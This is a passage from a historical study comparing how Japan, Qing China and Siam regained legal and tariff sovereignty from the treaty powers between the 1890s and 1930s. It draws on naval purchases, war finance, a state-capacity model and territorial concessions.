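British trade as a whole did not need the treaty, which raised duties on British goods. Nobody had consulted the merchants in the treaty ports, and they were furious when they read it. Shipbuilders had more to gain, because in February 1893 the Diet had voted money for Japan's first two heavy battleships. These would cost about £1 million each, and together they were worth well over half of Britain's average annual exports to Japan.

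Hymans argues that Britain sped up the treaty to win these orders. France had recently overtaken Britain as an exporter of warships, launching nearly 54,000 tons for foreign navies between 1887 and 1894 against just under 50,000 for Britain. In the preceding eight years, France had launched about 4,300 tons and Britain about 58,000. Japan had contributed to the change by hiring Louis-Émile Bertin, a French naval engineer, as chief adviser at one of its naval yards and ordering one ship after another from France. William Kirkwood, a lawyer who had worked for the British court at Yokohama, warned the politician George Curzon in 1893 that resentment over the *Chishima* case might send the battleship orders to France as well.

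The dates fit this argument. Japan invited selected British firms to tender for the ships in December 1893 and January 1894, and the Foreign Office decided to reopen treaty talks that January. On 7 May, Aoki had a discouraging meeting with Bertie and urged Tokyo to move faster on the ships. Japan signed contracts with Armstrong's at the end of May and with Thames Iron Works in early June. The talks then sped up, and the two countries signed the treaty in July.

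But Hymans found no document in which anyone offered the treaty in return for ships. Kimberley described the terms to the chancellor, Sir William Harcourt, in some detail and did not mention the ships. Aoki said he was in a hurry because of the risk of strikes in British shipyards. He also wanted the Diet to use its coming session to approve any money needed, and Suzuki notes that the Japanese government hoped to have the treaty signed before that session opened. The Diet's schedule could therefore explain the haste over both the ships and the treaty. The orders may well have made the Foreign Office more cooperative, but Bertie's memorandum is stronger evidence of its motives, because it gives reasons for negotiating and his superiors agreed with it.

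Russia played a smaller part. Bertie wrote that Britain, Japan and China all wanted to keep Russia out of Korea, which was a reason for Britain to avoid quarrelling with Japan but not to seek an alliance with it. The historian Ian Nish, whose work Hymans discusses, finds no sign that either British party was considering an alliance in 1894, when the government was unsure whether Japan could stand up even to China.

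If anything, the coming war gave Britain leverage over Japan. The British treated the crisis in Korea and the treaty as separate matters, but Suzuki finds that the Japanese thought they were linked. Throughout July the Japanese assured London that they would limit their operations in Korea and not interfere with British trade on the China coast, because they feared losing the treaty if they made a provocative move.

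Historians still disagree about which causes of treaty revision mattered most. Nish gives the most weight to British goodwill and a sense of justice, and less to the fear that Japan would denounce the treaties. Many Japanese historians credit the skill of Mutsu Munemitsu, the foreign minister. Hymans thinks Japan's reforms made revision possible and the ships determined its timing. None of these historians attributes revision to a Japanese victory.

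### What victory over China changed

Japan defeated China within nine months, although China had the two heaviest battleships in the region. In the Treaty of Shimonoseki, signed on 17 April 1895, China recognised Korea's independence and agreed to pay Japan 200 million taels of silver. It also ceded Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores islands and the Liaodong Peninsula in southern Manchuria. The treaty gave Japan trading privileges in China much like those it was trying to end at home.

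Six days later Russia, Germany and France told Japan to give Liaodong back. They said this was necessary for peace in East Asia, but Russia had its own plans for the area. Japan sought support from other powers, including Britain, but did not get it. With much of its army in China and the Russian navy nearby, Japan agreed in early May to return the peninsula. Under the convention that followed, which the *Directory and Chronicle 1901* (1901) prints, China paid another 30 million taels to get it back. In 1898 Russia leased its tip, including the naval base at Port Arthur.

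Zachmann (2016), in *Imperialism in a Nutshell*, asks why Japanese leaders either failed to foresee the Triple Intervention or thought they could resist it. Mutsu later defended the decision to yield, writing, "We advanced wherever we could, and halted when it was necessary to stop" (quoted in Japan Society, *We advanced wherever we could*).

Japan had beaten China but had not shown that it could beat Russia, let alone Russia with two allies. Its victory may even have encouraged the intervention, because a Japanese base at Port Arthur would have been much harder to remove a few years later.

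The victory did change opinions in London. According to his biographer, Bertie only then began to see the value of good relations with "the Rising Power in the Far East". But the victory didn't settle the legal question for everyone. In April 1895, with China already beaten, the Dutch prime minister, Joan Roell, told the British ambassador that he doubted the wisdom of Britain's "complete surrender" over the courts. He thought that Japan's progress in civilisation might justify it in a few years, but that this remained to be seen.

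Japan still needed each of the other powers to sign. The United States signed on 22 November 1894, during the war, as recorded in GovInfo's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Empire of Japan*. Japanese troops had captured Port Arthur only the day before, too late to have affected the terms. France and Germany held out until well after the war and demanded payment. In April 1896 the French and Japanese governments secretly agreed to exchange a treaty for warship orders. Japan ordered the cruiser *Azuma* and four torpedo boats from a French yard in June, and the two governments completed their treaty in August. Germany signed in April 1896, and Japan agreed to buy the cruiser *Yakumo* from a yard in Stettin.

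These deals are better evidence of useful rivalry among the treaty powers than any Kayaoglu found. France and Germany had long hinted that they would be more flexible than Britain on the treaties, hoping to win business. Once Britain had signed, they could no longer offer to go first and had only their own consent to bargain with. The rivalry did not stop France and Germany from acting with Russia over Liaodong.

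Victory helped here mainly through the Chinese indemnity, most of which Japan spent on warships, largely from Britain. Britain exported 218,000 tons of warships between 1895 and 1902, and Hymans names Japanese orders as the main reason for the recovery. France and Russia had lent China money to pay the indemnity, so Russia helped finance the Japanese fleet that later sank much of the Russian fleet.

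Japan's victory over China played no part in Britain's decision to give up extraterritoriality, but it probably helped somewhat with the governments that signed later. The 1894 treaty would have bound Britain even if Japan had lost. A defeat might well have made France, Germany and the Netherlands slower to follow, and would have left Japan without an indemnity to spend on their ships. But Britain had the most residents and trade in Japan and had been the main obstacle to revision, so the others would have found it hard to keep their courts there for long.

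Neither the treaty nor the victory brought equal treatment for Japanese who moved abroad. The 1894 treaty did not automatically apply to Canada, New Zealand or the Australian colonies, several of which wanted to restrict Asian immigration. Okuma, foreign minister again in 1896, protested strongly to Satow, by then the British minister in Tokyo. By early 1898 the two governments had stopped trying to bring these colonies into the treaty.

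### The alliance with Britain

The Triple Intervention had shown Japan the danger of facing several powers alone, and the alliance it signed with Britain on 30 January 1902 addressed that danger. If either ally went to war with one power over its interests in China or Korea, the other ally would stay neutral unless a second power joined the enemy, in which case it would fight too. France was Russia's ally, but if it joined Russia in a war against Japan, it would also face the Royal Navy.

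Japan's success in battle mattered much more to this agreement than to the treaty of 1894. By 1902 the British had seen Japan defeat China, and had seen its troops perform well in 1900 against the Boxers, an anti-foreign movement that had besieged the legations in Peking. Britain also needed help, because it could not easily match the French and Russian fleets in East Asia while protecting itself at home, but a weak ally would have been of little use to it.

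Japan went to war against Russia in 1904 with a largely British-built navy. Its fleet in 1894 had owed a great deal to the French engineer Bertin, but by 1904 British yards had built all six of its battleships. EBSCO's *Anglo-Japanese Treaty Brings Japan into World Markets* notes that senior Japanese officers had also trained in Britain. Japan bought the British ships from private firms eager for the work. It paid partly with the Chinese indemnity and partly with loans raised in London, after years of avoiding foreign debt.

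### The war with Russia

Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in February 1904. It could not pay for a long war out of taxes, so it sent Takahashi Korekiyo, the deputy governor of the Bank of Japan, to look for lenders. London banks would take only half of the first £10 million. Jacob Schiff, a New York banker who detested the Tsar's treatment of Russian Jews, arranged for Americans to take the rest.

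By the end of the war Takahashi had raised four loans with a face value of £82 million, which covered roughly two-fifths of its cost. The two loans of 1904 paid 6 per cent interest and the two of 1905 paid 4.5 per cent. Between the two pairs of loans, Port Arthur surrendered and the Japanese army won the battle of Mukden. Investors apparently grew more confident in Japan, and each victory made the next part of the war cheaper to finance. Japan had to pledge its customs revenue as security for the first loans, although treaties still limited how much of that revenue it could raise.

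On 27 and 28 May 1905, in the Tsushima Strait between Japan and Korea, Admiral Togo Heihachiro destroyed the fleet Russia had sent from the Baltic. The Russians lost most of their ships and more than 4,000 men, while the Japanese lost three torpedo boats and 117 men. One of Togo's four battleships was the *Fuji*, which Thames Iron Works had contracted to build six weeks before Britain signed the treaty of 1894. Her sister ship from Armstrong's had sunk after hitting a mine the year before. The *Azuma* and the *Yakumo*, which Japan had bought to secure its treaties with France and Germany, fought in the same battle.

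On land, Japan was close to the limit of its strength. It had lost some 70,000 men killed and wounded at Mukden, and was running short of trained officers and ammunition. Russia still had large forces in Europe and a railway to bring them east. Japan's generals urged the government to make peace, and days after Tsushima it privately asked President Theodore Roosevelt to mediate. The Treaty of Portsmouth, signed in September, gave Japan Russia's lease in Liaodong, the southern half of the island of Sakhalin and a free hand in Korea. Russia paid no indemnity. Crowds in Tokyo, who did not know how near exhaustion Japan was, rioted at the news.

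The war showed that Japan, fighting close to home and with borrowed money, could beat the forces Russia was able to send, but not that it could have fought for another year. Foreign governments could see the sunken ships more easily than the state of Japan's reserves, so they may have overestimated its strength. Britain had already agreed in August 1905 to a stronger alliance, in which each side would help the other if even one power attacked it.

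None of this could have affected the consular courts, which had closed six years earlier.

### Tariff autonomy in 1911

The treaty of 1894 also settled when Japan could regain control of its tariff. It came into force on 17 July 1899 for a term of twelve years, and after eleven years either side could give notice to end it. Japan gave notice as soon as it could, on 17 July 1910, and the treaty ended a year later. So before it fought either war, Japan already had a legal right to end the fixed tariff in July 1911.

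Japan still needed a new treaty, because without one its goods and citizens would have had no guaranteed treatment in British markets. A weaker country might have had to accept another fixed tariff in exchange for the treaty. Ayako Hotta-Lister, writing in Cortazzi and colleagues, describes how Japan avoided this. Komura Jutaro, foreign minister from 1908, insisted that Japan would limit its duties on British goods only if Britain gave something in return. His early proposals would have raised some of those duties to between three and five times their old level. British manufacturers and newspapers protested, and the House of Commons debated the new tariff in April 1910.

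Britain had an unusual difficulty in the talks because it already let in most goods from Japan and other countries duty-free, so it had no tariff cuts to offer. Under Komura's solution, Britain would promise to keep its main imports from Japan, such as silk textiles and lacquerware, free of duty, and Japan would in exchange lower its new duties on British cotton, woollen and iron goods. After the first year, either side could end the tariff arrangement with six to twelve months' notice.

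Britain and Japan signed the treaty on 3 April 1911. Britain obtained lower duties than Japan had planned, but its ships lost most of their right to carry cargo between Japanese ports. Japanese critics complained that their government had made generous cuts and received almost nothing. Japan did not change the duties on British goods until 1918, but from 1912 it could have done so after giving notice, and Komura thought this freedom mattered more than the rates.

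Hotta-Lister thinks that by 1910 the powers could no longer ignore Japan's wish for equal status. Japan's victory over Russia was surely part of the reason. The war also gave Japan a stronger motive to seek tariff autonomy. Japanese officials began to discuss it seriously almost as soon as the war ended, partly because they needed the revenue.

In other ways the war and the alliance weakened Japan's position. British opinion had turned against Japan after 1905, mainly because Japan was keeping other countries' trade out of Manchuria. The alliance was due to expire in 1915, and Kato Takaaki, the Japanese ambassador in London, and Valentine Chirol, the foreign editor of *The Times*, warned that a harsh tariff could prevent its renewal. Sir Claude MacDonald, the British ambassador in Tokyo, wrote that doubt about the renewal "would be a useful lever". He believed that without that doubt Japan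 might not have offered Britain lower duties. Japan also needed new foreign loans by 1910, and Hotta-Lister suggests that this may have made it reluctant to offend London.

Britain agreed in 1894 to a date when the fixed tariff would expire, so Japan did not need a victory to end it. Victory probably helped Japan refuse another tariff of the same kind. The American case suggests that the British alliance contributed only modestly, since the United States was not Japan's ally yet signed its own new treaty in February 1911, six weeks before Britain did.

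## Qing China, which bought the same weapons and lost

China could buy the same Western weapons as Japan, and until the late 1880s it arguably did more with them. The Qing dynasty lost the First Opium War to Britain in 1842, and over the next two decades it signed treaties that gave foreigners extraterritoriality and took away China's control of its tariff. China therefore faced the same powers as Japan, on much the same legal terms, and could copy the same Western advances. But its state was very different, so its defeat by Japan in 1894–1895 is a good test of how much state capacity mattered.

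### Arsenals, shipyards and translators

Between 1861 and 1895, Qing officials set up arsenals, shipyards, mines, telegraph lines and technical schools, in what historians call the Self-Strengthening Movement. Provincial leaders ran most of it. In 1865 Li Hongzhang, the governor of Jiangsu, worked with a customs official in Shanghai to acquire the largest foreign machine shop in China, along with 600 of its workers, and they turned it into the Jiangnan Arsenal. *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms* (Elman, 2004) reports that by mid-1867 the arsenal was making fifteen muskets a day. By the end of 1873 it had also made 4,200 modern Remington rifles, but they cost more than imported ones and were worse.

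The arsenal's ships were better. It built eleven between 1868 and 1876, including their engines. The largest, from 1872, had 1,800 horsepower and 26 guns. Yokosuka, Japan's leading naval dockyard, built its largest wooden warships in 1887–88, and they had 1,622 horsepower and 12 guns. Elman, drawing on the historian Meng Yue, thinks Chinese shipbuilding probably stayed slightly ahead of Japan's until 1889, when French engineers designed new steel and iron warships for Yokosuka. But both countries were well behind Europe, whose yards were already building ironclads with more advanced engines.

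The official Zuo Zongtang founded the other big shipyard in 1866 at Fuzhou, on the south-east coast, with French managers. It had spent 5.4 million taels by 1874 (a tael was about 36 grams of silver). That was nearly the same yearly rate as at Yokosuka, which spent about 2.6 million in its first four years, though Elman counts Fuzhou's spending in China's favour. Fuzhou also had a naval academy with British and French teachers. Its first class in naval construction began with 105 students and had 39 left at the end of 1873. The yard sent 26 students to Europe in 1877, and more in 1882 and 1886.

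China also had translators. At the Jiangnan Arsenal, the English missionary John Fryer and his Chinese colleagues translated books on manufacturing for the arsenal's school, but the school's staff avoided using them. The school taught algebra and mechanics, but it also drilled students in the essay form required for the civil service examinations, because passing those was still the best route to a career. China still had far fewer technical books in 1950 than Japan had in 1890, according to library counts by Juhász and colleagues.

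The first serious test came in 1884, during a war with France over Vietnam. A French squadron attacked the Fuzhou fleet next to its own shipyard and sank nine of its eleven ships, according to The China Project's *China’s ‘southern disaster’* (2023). Most of the Chinese ships were wooden, and no other Chinese fleet came to help.

Li Hongzhang bought most of his best ships abroad. His Beiyang (northern) Fleet acquired two German battleships and several fast British and German cruisers. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves*, Chinese propaganda films still claim that this fleet was larger than the United States Navy.

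### What was missing

The central government did not control enough of the country's money. Until the 1850s Beijing decided how the provinces could spend the taxes they collected. Then the Taiping Rebellion (1850–64) overran much of southern China, and the court let provincial leaders raise their own armies and pay for them with the *lijin*, a new tax on goods in transit. After the war the provinces negotiated a fixed sum with Beijing in advance and kept whatever they collected above it.

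The Fuzhou yard depended on customs and *lijin* revenue from nearby provinces and was always short of cash. It launched fifteen ships between 1869 and early 1874, but completed only nineteen in the next twenty-three years, as officials in Beijing and the provinces lost interest and its funds shrank.

Beijing did not know how much the provinces were collecting. Koyama and colleagues cite an estimate that the state's reported silver income rose from 105 million taels in 1903 to 235 million in 1908, as a coming reform encouraged provinces to declare revenue they had been hiding. Japan's eight-to-one lead in tax per head in 1884 is based on a figure of 77 million taels for Chinese revenue. If the provinces were hiding a similar share then, the true ratio was probably less than four to one. China still taxed much less per head than Japan, but part of the state's apparent poverty was a lack of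 central control.

China also had far fewer railways than Japan. Its first working line, the 14.5-kilometre Wusong Railway, lasted only until 1877, when the authorities tore it down amid local unrest. Koyama and colleagues find that China was behind Japan in railways, telegraph lines, post offices and steamships before the war of 1894. China had no equivalent of Japan's compulsory schools, which by 1890 had enrolled 91 per cent of boys and 72 per cent of girls.

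Businesses did better than arsenals. The China Merchants' Steam Navigation Company, which had large government loans but aimed to make a profit, was the biggest shipping firm in China by 1876. By 1910 Chinese textile mills produced less per machine than Japanese mills but about four-fifths as much as British ones, even though China's government was close to collapse. Mill owners could buy machines and hire people to run them without much help from Beijing, while a navy depended on government funding.

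The court could not agree on its priorities. In 1874 senior officials argued over whether to spend on the north-western frontier, where Russia was advancing, or on the coast. Reformers risked being called traitors, and the court quietly encouraged such accusations to keep powerful governors in check. Li wrote privately that he looked in the mirror and saw a man in grave danger. The Empress Dowager Cixi, who dominated the court, diverted naval funds to refurbish her Summer Palace, according to Chiculture, a Hong Kong educational website.

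### The Battle of the Yalu

The northern fleet met the Japanese near the mouth of the Yalu River on 17 September 1894, after escorting troops there. Each side had about a dozen ships in the battle. Elman notes that most historians have considered China's navy the stronger, but others think it was stronger only in totals such as tonnage and weight of shell.

China had the two heaviest ships, the *Dingyuan* and the *Zhenyuan*, each with four 12-inch guns and a belt of armour up to 14 inches thick. No Japanese ship could match them. But the big guns had short barrels, so their shells travelled slowly and were inaccurate at long range. The guns could also fire only in certain directions, which forced the Chinese to fight with their ships' bows towards the enemy. The best Japanese cruisers carried many smaller quick-firing guns.

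Admiral Ding Ruchang tried to form his ships into a line side by side, with the battleships in the middle. But the ships had different speeds and some captains misread the signals, so the fleet arrived in a wedge with the weaker ships trailing on both sides. The signal book was in English, which reportedly few of the officers knew well. The navy had sent officers to train in Britain, but most of the crews were much less well trained.

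The Chinese opened fire at 5,000 metres, too far away to do damage. Admiral Ito Sukeyuki's ships held their fire for another twenty minutes while they steamed across the front of the Chinese formation at about twice its speed. Four fast cruisers then turned around its right end and battered the two old ships there, while the main Japanese squadron circled behind, trapping the Chinese between them. Japanese shells could not pierce the battleships' armour, but they killed many of the men on deck.

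Some Chinese shells contained cement or porcelain, and others were the wrong size for the guns. Philo McGiffin, an American adviser with the fleet, said that many powder charges were thirteen years old and had been condemned. Because ammunition was scarce, the crews had rarely practised with live rounds. Li had wanted to put off a battle until he could get more ammunition, but the court called him a coward and refused.

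China lost five ships and had about 1,350 men killed or wounded, while Japan lost no ships and had 380 casualties. Both Chinese battleships survived, so the armour China had bought did protect them.

China's most important ships came from Germany and Britain, so the defeat is weak evidence about the quality of Chinese shipbuilding. Bad equipment was not the main reason the army lost, either. Allen Fung, whose work Elman discusses, finds that Chinese troops were well armed early in the war but less well trained than the Japanese, and outnumbered in the major battles. Although China had many times Japan's population, it could not put more men on the battlefield, probably in large part because its provincial armies were separate and it lacked railways.

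China had four regional fleets, but only the northern one fought as a fleet. A few ships had come from elsewhere, including the *Kwan Chia*, which Fuzhou had built for the Guangdong fleet. The Chinese had to scuttle it. The historian John Rawlinson, whom Elman also cites, blames the rival squadrons on weak imperial institutions and strong regional loyalties. These loyalties had a practical basis in how China paid for its ships. Provinces had funded the Fuzhou fleet in return for coastal protection, so a southern official who sent his ships north would have given up what his province had paid for. He could not count on Beijing to replace any that sank, and the northern fleet had not saved Fuzhou in 1884.

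### Why size could be a weakness

Koyama and colleagues offer an explanation that does not assume Chinese officials were less able or more conservative than Japanese ones. In their model, a country is a line of length L, with taxable income spread evenly along it. A foreign threat of strength T arrives at one end or both, and loses α of its strength for each unit of distance it travels inland.

The government chooses a base and builds state capacity M there, at a cost that rises with the square of M. Its capacity falls by β for each unit of distance from the base. It stops a threat at the first point where its capacity at least equals what remains of the threat. If a stretch longer than δ goes unprotected, the people there revolt and the government falls. The government must therefore stop every serious threat within δ of the frontier.

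With only one threat, it can put its base close to that frontier and needs capacity of just T − αδ. This fits China before 1839, when the main danger came from the northern steppe and the capital, Beijing, was nearby. With serious threats at both ends, one government has to reach both frontiers from a single base. If the threats are equal, the best place is the middle, and the paper's Proposition 2 gives the capacity it needs:

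M = T + βL/2 − (α + β)δ

The middle term is the price of distance, and it grows with the size of the country.

The paper's own illustrative numbers set L at 18 for China, after its eighteen provinces, and 2 for Japan, after its two main regions. Income is 10 per unit of length, α is 4, β is 8, δ is 0.4, and capacity costs 10 + 0.1M². Suppose each threat has a strength of 5. (This value is also illustrative, and none of the numbers is an estimate.)

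| | Income | Capacity needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, two threats | 20 | 8.2 | 17 |
| China, one threat | 180 | 3.4 | 11 |
| China, two threats, one government | 180 | 72.2 | 531 |
| China, two threats, two governments | 180 | 3.4 each | 22 in total |

Japan can just afford to defend both ends of the country from one centre. China has nine times Japan's income, but the same defence would cost it about thirty-two times as much, nearly three times its income. It can solve this cheaply by splitting in two, with one government at each frontier.

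Splitting becomes a problem when China tries to reform. Surveying land, suppressing bandits and overruling local interests all require a government with some capacity everywhere it rules. Japan's government already has this, because defending both ends of a short country also covers the middle. In the divided China, a capacity of 3.4 falls to zero less than half a unit from each base, leaving most of the interior with no effective government. Each half would have to raise its capacity to 36.1, at an extra cost of 129. Reform would then pay only if it raised income from 10 to more than 24 per unit of length. People in a large country gain as much from a successful reform as people in a small one, but their government has to spend much more before it can start.

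Koyama and colleagues think this helps explain the quarrels at court. If reform is worthwhile only when it succeeds on a large scale, officials who disagree about its chances will also disagree about whether to try it at all. In Japan, leaders argued mostly about the speed and method of reform.

The result depends heavily on β, the rate at which authority weakens with distance. The paper ties β to premodern transport and communications, and railways and telegraphs would have reduced it. If β were 2 instead of 8, one government could defend both of China's frontiers for 52 out of its income of 180. The model therefore doesn't explain why China did not solve the problem by building railways. Part of the reason may be that the government had too little capacity in the interior to overcome opposition to them. Robert Hart, the Briton who ran China's customs service, wrote that the court's policy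 "was not to guide but to follow events".

### Other explanations

The Taiping war is a problem for the model because it moved money and armies to the provinces before the court had worked out how to deal with Western fleets. Zuo Zongtang had already argued that coastal provinces should be able to fight the British on their own, which supports Koyama and colleagues. But a rebellion that spread across southern China would probably have forced the court to rely on the provinces even if no Western ship had arrived. The model also fits the fleets imperfectly, because it divides China between a land frontier and a sea frontier, while the northern and southern fleets both guarded the sea.

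An older view blames culture. The American historian Mary Wright argued in the 1950s that Confucian ideology was incompatible with modernisation, though the Taiwanese historian Wang Ermin disputed this. Popular hostility to Western technology cannot explain the difference by itself, because Japan had plenty of it. Some Japanese farmers rebelled in 1873–74 after hearing that the government was draining people's blood and sending it along telegraph wires to foreigners. The Japanese government crushed these revolts, while the Qing often gave way to popular opposition. Ideology could still have mattered among Chinese officials, many of whom thought the old institutions needed no change. Koyama and colleagues show that these officials could have had practical reasons for caution, but not that they acted on those reasons.

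The Qing emperors were Manchus ruling a Han Chinese majority. The provincial leaders who built the arsenals and raised the new armies were mostly Han, so the court had an extra reason to fear giving them power. Koyama and colleagues point out that supporters and opponents of reform did not divide along ethnic lines. This counts against ethnicity as a cause of the dispute over reform, but less so as a cause of the distrust between the court and the provinces.

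Some recent historians deny that late Qing state-building failed. Elman argues that the defeat of 1895 made people forget what the arsenals and schools had achieved, and *China and the World History of Science* describes how both sides rewrote their histories afterwards. These historians have a good case on technology but a weaker one on the state, because Elman concedes that China's early lead in ships and spending did not bring better organisation or training.

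### Why China's treaties stayed in force

Before 1894, China already had much of the reputation that battlefield proof, the fourth condition, is supposed to provide. Suzuki argues that by the 1880s it had become the most influential power in East Asia, strong enough to impose what was in effect an unequal treaty on Korea. In January 1894, Bertie still rated China's navy slightly above Japan's. Yet Britain agreed that year to give up its courts in Japan and kept those in China, so a reputation for naval strength was evidently not enough to change the legal terms.

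Foreign governments had a practical reason to treat the two countries differently. Anti-missionary riots and attacks on foreigners were common in China, and the authorities often could not prevent them and could only pay compensation afterwards. Britain was unlikely to hand its subjects over to the courts of a government that could not protect them, however many battleships China had. Weak state capacity therefore probably helped keep the treaties in place directly, as well as by contributing to China's defeat in the war.

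Defeat made Chinese leaders much keener on reform. They had now seen what reform had done for Japan, and in the model a large state needs a higher expected return before it will act. After eight foreign powers invaded northern China in 1900 to suppress the Boxers, the court announced sweeping changes to government, education and the army. It also created provincial assemblies, which helped lead their provinces to declare independence from Beijing after soldiers mutinied at Wuchang in 1911. The dynasty fell in 1912. Britain and the United States did not give up extraterritoriality in China until 1943.

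## Siam and Ethiopia, which did not industrialise

Siam never defeated a great power and built little modern industry, yet by 1937 Britain had given up its last legal privileges there, six years before it did so in China. Ethiopia destroyed an Italian army in 1896 with imported rifles, but in 1908 it signed a treaty that gave foreign consuls a role in its courts. If victory in battle freed countries from such treaties, we would expect the opposite results.

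### Siam between two empires

Sir John Bowring, the governor of Hong Kong, negotiated Britain's treaty with Siam in 1855. It placed British subjects under a consul in Bangkok and, as SarDesai notes in *Thailand Remains Independent*, limited the duty on British imports to 3 per cent. Under the original text, the consul and Siamese officers jointly settled disputes between Britons and Siamese. A supplementary agreement of 1856, quoted in *The Passing of Extraterritoriality in Siam* (1928), let the consul decide alone if the defendant was British.

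Historians disagree about whether Britain forced Siam to sign. LSE's *The Bowring Treaty of 1855 and the Transformation of Siamese/Thai Foreign Policies* (2023) argues that it did not, because London's instructions to Bowring did not call for gunboats and the Siamese court expected to profit from trade. But Numnonda's *The Anglo-Siamese Negotiations, 1900-1909* notes that Bowring told the Siamese that many British warships were in the China Sea, while assuring them that he disliked the idea of using force. Both accounts could be right, since Bowring could have hinted at a threat that London had not ordered.

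The consul's powers mattered little at first, because only a handful of Britons lived in Bangkok and they could not travel far outside it. They mattered much more once Britain and France had taken over the countries around Siam. Shans, Malays, Lao, Cambodians and others could then claim foreign protection, including some whose families had lived in Siam for generations. By 1892 about 10,000 Asian residents of Siam had British status, and some 6,000 later had French status. According to Numnonda, some of them passed as Siamese when suing and produced foreign papers when sued. In 1904 the French consul demanded the release of a man named Ploy, who had a certificate describing him as a French Cambodian. The Siamese found that he and his father were Siamese and had served in the navy for more than ten years, but still had to hand him over.

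In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its territory east of the Mekong. King Chulalongkorn and his ministers concluded that they could not defend the country by force. In 1895 the king listed three ways to protect it: negotiating settlements, keeping enough strength to maintain order, and reforming the administration. He had been working on the third since 1892, setting up ministries on foreign models, sending students abroad and hiring foreign experts.

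The rivalry between Britain and France gave Siam only limited help. In 1896 the two powers guaranteed the central part of the kingdom without consulting Siam. This left the outlying provinces exposed, and Siam later gave up several of them. A secret convention of 1897 also limited Siam's ability to play other countries off against Britain, because it required British consent before Siam could grant concessions in the Malay Peninsula.

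### What Siam paid for its courts

Siam recovered its jurisdiction in stages. Many of the agreements relied on what Siam called International Courts, which were Siamese courts where a foreign consul could attend and, if he objected, take over the case. The table draws mainly on Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) and Numnonda.

| Year | Other party | What Siam gained | What Siam gave |
|---|---|---|---|
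| 1899 | Britain | Limits on who could register as British | No territory |
| 1904 | France | Similar limits, and French withdrawal from Chantaburi | Krat and two areas west of the Mekong |
| 1905 | Denmark, Italy | Similar limits | Nothing |
| 1907 | France | Jurisdiction over France's Asian subjects, in stages, and the return of Krat | Battambang, Siem Reap and Sisophon |
| 1909 | Britain | Jurisdiction over all British subjects, in stages, and the end of the 1897 convention | Four Malay states |
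| 1913 | Denmark | Terms like Britain's | Nothing |

Only Britain and France, the two countries with colonies next to Siam, took territory from it in exchange for concessions. Denmark and Italy had no colonies on its borders, and they made similar concessions without getting anything in return.

The 1909 treaty with Britain was the most important of these. Edward Strobel, an American law professor who was Siam's general adviser, proposed in 1907 that Siam give Britain the states of Kedah, Kelantan and Trengganu. He argued that Siam barely controlled them and would eventually lose them for nothing, and he compared the transfer to amputating a diseased limb. The king told Strobel, "As to Kelantan and Trengganu, I feel no interest in those States".

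This resembles a solution to the problem of distance that Koyama and colleagues describe in China. Siam lacked the means to govern its far south properly, so it withdrew to the area it could govern.

The final treaty transferred Perlis as well. In return, British subjects who registered after the treaty came under ordinary Siamese courts at once. Those who had already registered came under the International Courts until Siam completed its legal codes. British subjects also gained the right to own land and live anywhere in Siam. The treaty covered Europeans, an important improvement on the French treaty, in which France had given up jurisdiction only over its Asian subjects. But Siam had to put a European judge on the bench in cases involving Europeans, and a European legal adviser in cases involving Britain's Asian subjects.

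The British-run Federated Malay States also lent Siam £4 million at 4 per cent to build a railway down the peninsula. They had offered 3¾ per cent if they could build the line themselves, but Siam refused, giving up a saving of £10,000 a year on the full loan to keep control of construction. Siam then offered Britain the Langkawi Islands and Rahman in exchange for the lower rate. Ralph Paget, the British negotiator, kept the rate at 4 per cent and still obtained the islands and the southern part of Rahman.

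Many Siamese officials thought Siam had given up too much land. They expected Britain to ask for less each year because more and more foreigners were coming under Siamese jurisdiction. Later events partly support them. Denmark accepted terms like Britain's in 1913 without compensation, and by the 1920s even Britain and France were not asking for land in return for jurisdiction, though this may be because they already had the land they wanted. Strobel also thought Siam was giving up the Malay states mainly to end the secret convention, which he considered the worst agreement Siam had ever signed. Siam remained under some restrictions, because it had to promise not to give other countries territory or coaling stations in the peninsula.

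The rulers of the Malay states had no say. The Sultan of Kedah complained, "My country and my people have been sold as one sells a bullock". The Sultan of Trengganu said the Siamese were giving away something that had never belonged to them.

Rivalry between France and Britain had an effect in Siam that is not seen in the Japanese case. Numnonda believes that France's 1907 treaty gave the British talks the push they needed. Britain did not want to fall behind France in legal reform or in territory, so Siam regained more of its jurisdiction but also lost more land to its neighbours.

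### War, America and the treaties of 1925

Siam declared war on Germany and Austria-Hungary on 22 July 1917, which ended their extraterritorial rights there, and the peace treaties confirmed this. Siam sent only about 1,300 men to Europe, and they did little fighting, so the war did not change anyone's estimate of Siam's strength. Siam gained by joining the winning side and gave up little to do so.

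The United States went further in a treaty of 16 December 1920. It gave up its consular courts but kept a temporary right to withdraw cases from Siamese courts. It also agreed that Siam could set its own tariff, provided the other treaty powers accepted this without asking for anything in return. The United States had little to lose, as the American minister in Bangkok thought missionaries were almost the only private Americans interested in the negotiations, according to Oblas's *Treaty Revision and the Role of the American Foreign Affairs Adviser 1909-1925*.

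The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the United Kingdom and Siam* (1926) shows that Britain set the same condition on tariffs in 1925. The condition gave even small trading countries a veto. It probably also helped Siam resist demands for payment, since paying one country would have released the others from their promises. Siam signed treaties with twelve governments between 1920 and 1926. One was Japan, which had obtained consular rights in Siam while getting rid of the same system at home. *The Passing of Extraterritoriality in Siam* dates the last ratification, Belgium's, to March 1927.

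Siam gave up no territory in the British and French treaties of 1925, but they did not make it fully independent in law and trade. For ten years Siam could not charge import duties above 5 per cent on British cotton goods, iron, steel or machinery. Britain could also withdraw cases against British subjects from any Siamese court except the highest, until five years after all of Siam's legal codes were in force.

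Siam finished putting the codes into force in 1935, according to Koompirochana's *Siam in British Foreign Policy 1855-1938*. Under the 1925 terms, Britain could therefore have kept withdrawing cases until 1940. Siam instead negotiated new, equal treaties, and British extraterritoriality ended in 1937, after 82 years.

Siam is good evidence that a country could get rid of these treaties without a battlefield victory, though the lack of one may have left it worse off. British courts closed in Japan in 1899, and Japan could set its own tariff from 1911. Siam waited much longer for both and had to give Britain and France territory in exchange, which Japan never did. Some of this difference was probably due to geography, since Japan had no land border with a British or French colony.

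### What the foreign advisers did

Siam hired people who understood the treaty powers' law and politics. Its chief foreign-affairs adviser from 1892 to 1902 was a Belgian, and after him it looked for an American. The Siamese minister in Paris, who led the search, rejected one Dutch candidate partly because he thought the Dutch were too friendly with France. He also thought an American would win sympathy in Washington.

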